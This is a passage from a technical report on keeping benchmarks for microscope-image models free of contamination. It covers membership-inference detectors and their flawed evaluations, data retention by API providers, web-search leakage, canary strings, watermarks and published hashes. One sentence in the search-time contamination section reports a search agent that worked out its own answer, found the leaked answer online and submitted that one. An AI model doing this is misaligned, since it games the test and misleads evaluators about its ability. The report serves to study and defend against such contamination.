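It takes many images to show that a detector has a low false-alarm rate. If a detector flags none of 60 unpublished images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unpublished images with no false alarms.

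The same check works for methods that measure a fall in accuracy. A tester can also shuffle the options or edit the images in an unpublished test, and if accuracy falls as much as on the published test, memorisation is not the explanation. For the order test, a laboratory could group a private set of questions by slide, as PathVQA appears to do. No model can have trained on that file, so a low $p$ would be a false alarm caused by the grouping.

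### Detectors that detect the date

Testing on images known to be outside the training data can also make a useless detector look good. If all the training images are old and all the unpublished ones are new, a detector that responds only to an image's age will separate them perfectly.

This has happened repeatedly in research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership inference methods. For each dataset, they built a simple "blind" classifier that used only the examples' text and had no access to any model. These classifiers could have done no better than guessing if the examples inside and outside the training data had been alike, but they outperformed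 the best published method on all eight datasets.

The WikiMIA dataset takes its examples of training data from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its examples of text outside the training data from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best published method identified 43.2% of the training examples. The blind classifier identified 94.7% from the words alone, and checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 onwards identified 52.3%.

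Dates were not the only clue:

- The makers of LAION-MI, a set of images with captions, had tried hard to match the two groups. But they had translated the non-members' captions into English by computer, and the translation software never produced certain characters that appeared in some of the original captions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the blind classifier found 8.9% of the training examples, compared with 2.5% for the best published method.
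- In a set of old books from Project Gutenberg, the two groups covered the same publication years. The website had changed the format of its introductory text, however, so that a link ending in ".htm" now ended in ".html". By exploiting details of this kind, the blind classifier found 55.1% of the training examples, against 18.8%.
- Even research papers from two consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely to mention it as those from February.

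The published methods may still detect training data, but these results show that the evaluations didn't separate this from detection of these other differences. Das and colleagues recommend evaluating methods on models whose developers split the data at random, trained on one part and held out the rest. DataComp, a project that trained CLIP models on random samples from a larger collection, makes this possible for images with captions.

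#### The same problem with images

*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced VL-MIA, a dataset for evaluating these methods on multimodal models. Its non-member images were recent Flickr photographs or AI-generated pictures from DALL-E, so they were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. However, they also differed from the training images in date or style.

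In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this mattered. They gave VL-MIA's images to the encoder DINOv2 and trained a simple classifier on its output, without using any of the models under test. They report the classifier's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier reached 0.949 on the Flickr photographs and 0.729 on the DALL-E pictures. The best previously reported result for a detection method on VL-MIA was 0.82.

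They then built a fairer evaluation by training a multimodal model entirely on public data, so that they knew which images it had trained on. For each of its three training stages, they collected 1,000 training images and 1,000 others from similar sources and dates. DINOv2 could now barely separate the groups, with AUROCs from 0.515 to 0.583. Ten detection methods, including versions of Min-K%, an earlier method related to Min-K%++, scored between 0.407 and 0.527. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best of them found 7.8% of the training images.

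Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that the methods did no better than guessing, but some did worse. With 2,000 images, an AUROC of 0.407 is too far below 0.5 to be chance, so the methods were probably still responding to small differences between the groups. That score came from the stage where DINOv2 separated the groups most easily.

The study's matching may also have made detection artificially hard. It checked the non-members against the training data only with file fingerprints, which miss resized copies. Many non-members came from a collection gathered from the web at about the same time as the training images, so some could have been such copies. Correctly detecting one would have been counted as a false alarm. The study also covers only one fairly small model and no scientific images, and the model's training data was so large that any one image may have left little trace. A famous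 figure that appears many times in the training data might be easier to detect.

Some methods judge a whole set of images instead of one at a time. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes several and acknowledges that they too rely on the reference images and the images in question coming from the same distribution. It leaves the effect of differences between the two sets to future work.

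#### Checking micrographs before using them

Published and unpublished micrographs could easily differ as much as the two groups in VL-MIA, because of labels, compression or a new camera. Miyamoto and colleagues recommend testing for such differences with an image-only classifier before evaluating any detector. For micrographs, a tester could do this in four steps:

1. Export both groups in the same format, size and compression, with the same labelling.
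2. Train a simple classifier to separate them, using an encoder that is not part of the model under test. Do the same with the wording of the questions.
3. Measure how well the classifiers do on images and questions left out of their training.
4. If either does much better than guessing, choose new images or questions.

A classifier trained on a few dozen micrographs may miss a real difference, so a result near 0.5 is not conclusive. An average can also hide a few unusual images that are easy to identify, as it did in LAION-MI. The tester should therefore compare the detector with the blind classifiers both on average and at the same low false-alarm rate.

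The best comparison would again use a collection whose published images had been chosen at random, so that the unpublished images shared their specimens, instruments and dates. A detector might flag an unpublished image because the model had trained on related published images. This design would correctly count that as a false alarm, since the question is whether the model trained on the image itself.

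## How long does an unpublished image stay unseen?

An unpublished image is useful for testing only until a copy of it or a description of what it shows reaches the model. This can happen when the test's makers release the image, when scientists publish the study it came from, when a tester sends it to a commercial model, or when a model searches the web during the test.

### Release and publication

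Burgess and colleagues posted all of MicroVQA on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. The licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the images if they give credit and keep the same licence, so deleting the page would not remove copies people had already made.

Some test makers require people to request access before downloading. This slows copying but can't prevent it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that anyone with access can upload their own copy. They found such copies of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, with the answers included.

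An image can also become public separately from the test. If the laboratory uses the example micrograph in a private test and publishes it in a paper six months later, the image and its caption can then enter PubMed Central and, from there, a collection such as BIOMEDICA. Even if the paper shows only a neighbouring field of view, the finding and an image from the same source are now public. Images that a laboratory never intends to publish stay unseen longer, unless a journal or funder requires it to deposit all its raw images.

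### Why a date rule expires

MicroVQA uses only articles published after January 2024, which protects the whole set only from models with a training cut-off no later than that. If a model's cut-off is October 2024, only the images published after October are safe. Two of the models in the original study, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Pixtral Large, came out in late 2024, so their developers could already have collected some of the articles. The leading models of late 2026 almost certainly have cut-offs later than the publication of both the articles and MicroVQA, so the rule no longer protects against them.

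The rule never covered images from public repositories. The repositories that *MicroVQA* lists include OpenCell, a collection of microscope images described in a 2022 article.

Test makers could make a date rule last longer by giving each image's publication date. A tester could then score a model only on images published after its training cut-off. The number of usable images would still shrink with each new model, eventually to zero.

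### What commercial providers keep

To test a commercial model, a laboratory usually has to send its images to the company. The main providers promise not to train on images that paying customers submit through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model), but they may keep copies for a while.

OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps logs, which may include prompts, for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services. It keeps uploaded files, batches of requests and the contents of its evaluation tool until the customer deletes them, so a tester who sends micrographs as a batch should delete them afterwards.

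OpenAI promises approved customers who ask for zero data retention that it will not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It makes an exception for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review. A hospital that tests models on clinical photographs of children should allow for the possibility that some will be flagged by mistake and kept.

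In a 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google similarly promises not to use prompts, images or responses from paid services to improve its products, although it does log them. Private images are therefore covered only if the tester activates billing before sending them.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It can keep them longer for a safety investigation or a legal requirement, and it does not offer zero data retention for these models. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, the company promises not to use the data to train new Claude models.

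*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company was backing away from this data retention policy after complaints from businesses. The headline overstates the change. Anthropic will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control, but it is introducing this option in phases from autumn 2026, and its standard policy still applies to everyone else.

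If the companies keep these promises, sending a micrograph through a paid API should not put it in a training set. Outsiders can't check whether they do, and the promises may not cover chatbot apps. A collaborator who uploads the micrograph to one from a personal account may be giving the company permission to train on it.

An ordinary test question gives the model's provider the image and the wording but not the answer. If an AI model marks the replies, that model's provider also receives the reference answers.

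### Searching the web during the test

A model with web search can find a test's answers even if none of the test was in its training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues called this search-time contamination. They gave three public tests to Perplexity's search agents and logged every page the agents retrieved. The agents found copies of the test on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% in a test of graduate-level science. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the leaked answer and submitted the leaked one.

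The leaked questions might have been easier than the rest, so the researchers asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. They make up so little of each test that this would change an overall score by roughly half a point at most. Agents can still find answers on other sites when one is blocked. The researchers also tried search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

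Older tests are more exposed because more websites have copied them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. The agent retrieved pages that revealed the answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA (2022), but only 1% of those in MedXpertQA (2025). Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another older test.

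Their estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4% is less certain. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious links (20.8%). Those 77 questions may have been harder. The agent retrieved an answer for only three of the 149, and those answers could have added at most 2 points.

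Even if a test has never been online, a search can find a paper that reports the result a question asks about, and the model can then answer without interpreting the micrograph.

SEE allows a rough check on how often this happens. Eleven models answered all 1,116 questions again with web search, and ten of them could also run code. Average accuracy rose by 4.0 points on the public questions and by 6.2 points on the 67 withheld ones, which use unpublished data. The withheld figure comes from subtracting the public results from the full results. If the models had often found the answers in source papers, the tools should have helped more with the public questions.

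The difference could be chance, because so few questions were withheld, and some of the gains came from running code. Han and colleagues examined the answers that changed and attributed only one of 708 tool-assisted corrections to finding the answer directly. Most of SEE is now online with its answers, so future models may find them more often.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that search engines' date filters are not reliable enough to restrict a search to pages from before a test's release. They recommend stronger safeguards or a frozen, dated copy of the web. Turning search off is simpler when the purpose is to measure how well a model interprets images. It also prevents the model from copying a private question into a search engine, which may log it.

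### Canary strings

Test makers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text such as a long random identifier, to their files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can check whether a model reproduces the string, which would be strong evidence that it trained on a document containing it. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, includes a canary string. Burgess and colleagues put canary strings in MicroVQA too.

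*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the method depends on developers knowing about the strings and acting on them. A developer who wants to train on the test can ignore them.

Canary strings have a more basic weakness with images, because the text is easy to separate from the picture. Someone who saves a MicroVQA image and puts it in a lecture leaves the string behind, and so does software that takes images from a dataset and gives them new captions. An image encoder trained only on pictures never processes the string, even if the string is in the same folder.

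Putting the string in the image file's metadata helps only until someone takes a screenshot or a program converts the file to another format. A string printed across the picture would survive copying, but it could hide details of the cells. A model that reproduces the string may have trained on a text file from the test and none of the images.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes marking the questions. A language model rewords them, slightly favouring words chosen by a secret key, and a model trained on the reworded questions picks up a trace of that bias. The researchers inserted watermarked tests into the training data of language models with 1 billion parameters. Detection became more certain with more copies or a stronger watermark. Unlike a canary string, this mark is hard to remove without rewriting the question, but it is also lost if someone copies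 only the image.

### SEE's withheld questions

Keeping images secret protects them better, but a small withheld set can't reveal much about contamination. The SEE team seems to have withheld 67 of its 1,116 questions to protect the contributors' unpublished data, not to detect contamination. That reason will no longer apply if the contributors publish. The team also released the models' answers to the 1,049 public questions, so others can check the marking.

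If a model scores 55% on 67 questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{67}} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12 percentage points either way. Suppose a future model trains on the public questions and this raises its score on them from 55% to 65%, while it still scores 55% on the withheld ones. The margin of error on that 10-point gap would also be about 12 points, so the gap could be chance. Reducing the margin on the withheld score to 5 points would take about 380 questions, a third of the test.

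The withheld questions are also not fully private. The SEE team sent all 1,116 to 28 models, including some run by outside companies, and eleven of the models answered them again with web search. The AI models that marked the answers and classified the mistakes also received the reference answers. There is no evidence that anyone has trained on the questions, but their secrecy now depends partly on how each company handles its logs.

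The split may become more useful with time, because the published scores can serve as the "before" measurement in the before-and-after design described earlier. If later models improve much more on the public questions than on the withheld ones, contamination would be a plausible explanation, though only a large difference would be noticeable.

### Secrecy against reproducibility

Secret tests are hard to check, which is a strong argument for releasing everything. Despite what they found, Wang, Zhang and colleagues call public tests essential because researchers can compare models on the same material and build on each other's results. Outsiders can also find mistakes. Asadi and colleagues could show how many of MicroVQA's questions models answer without the images because Burgess and colleagues had released the whole test. Outside checking is especially valuable for unpublished images, since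 fewer people have checked the reference answers.

Openness also matters when test makers have a commercial interest. SEE's makers work mainly at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and SEE tests three of them. Outsiders can't inspect the withheld questions or confirm that nobody used them in training. The scores show no sign of such training, since the three Qwen models got an average of 36% of the withheld questions right and 37% of the public ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that withholding questions limits how well others can reproduce their results.

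Whether to release a test therefore depends partly on its purpose. Release does little harm to a study of the mistakes that current models make, because those models have already finished training. But if a test is meant to show how future models handle new images, releasing all of it leaves no images that those models can be assumed not to have seen.

#### Submission servers

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* recommends the isolated server described earlier. The server's operator would report the scores, and everyone else would have to trust the operator's images and marking.

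The audit also recommends limiting how often developers can submit, because a developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best benefits partly from luck. If their mistakes were unrelated, the top-scoring of 20 equally good models would beat their average by about 11 points on 67 questions and about 3 points on 1,000. The real effect would be smaller because versions of the same model share many mistakes, but it is another reason to avoid a small withheld portion.

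Testing open models doesn't require a submission server, because a laboratory can download them and run them on a computer with no internet connection. Companies are unlikely to hand over their commercial models, so the practical way to test those is through an API with zero data retention and no web search.

#### Regular replacement

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, suggests updating tests continually and monitoring them for leaks. *GISA* (2026), a test of search assistants, includes a "live" group of questions whose answers its makers update periodically. Updating the answers works for facts that change, but the answer to a question about a micrograph stays the same, so an image test needs new images to stay new.

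Burgess and colleagues say they could rewrite their questions to create a "MicroVQA-2" if newer models find new shortcuts. This could also make memorised questions less useful, but a model could still recall the captions of the old images.

Replacing images makes scores more difficult to compare over time, because the new images may be easier or harder. Testing the same models on both sets would show how much the difficulty had changed, as long as those models had not trained on the old set.

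#### Publishing file hashes in advance

Before testing any models, a laboratory should publish file hashes (the exact fingerprints described earlier) of its images, questions and answers, to show that it didn't change them after seeing the results. A separate hash for each item lets the laboratory release some items and keep others secret.

Anyone who guesses a short answer, such as "in the nucleus", can check the guess by calculating its hash and comparing it with the laboratory's. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random code to the answer before calculating the hash, then revealing the code when it releases the answer.

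The laboratory should also keep a hash of each image as the model received it. For SEE, the software compressed images that exceeded certain limits. Some of the records for its main results lack hashes of the processed images, so nobody can confirm from those records exactly which files the models received.

Published hashes could also help developers remove leaked images from training data without seeing the test. Unlike a canary string, a hash still works when an image circulates without its text, but only if the file is unchanged.

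#### Combining secrecy with delayed release

Test makers can release some images immediately and withhold the rest. A laboratory with 1,200 images could publish hashes for all of them, withhold 400 chosen at random and release the other 800. The random choice would make the two groups comparable. With one question per image, a model's score on the withheld images would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

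After two years, the laboratory could release the 400 images so that others could check the earlier scores, and withhold 400 new ones. Writing each new set of questions would take specialists 200 to 270 hours if they worked at the pace of MicroVQA's biologists.
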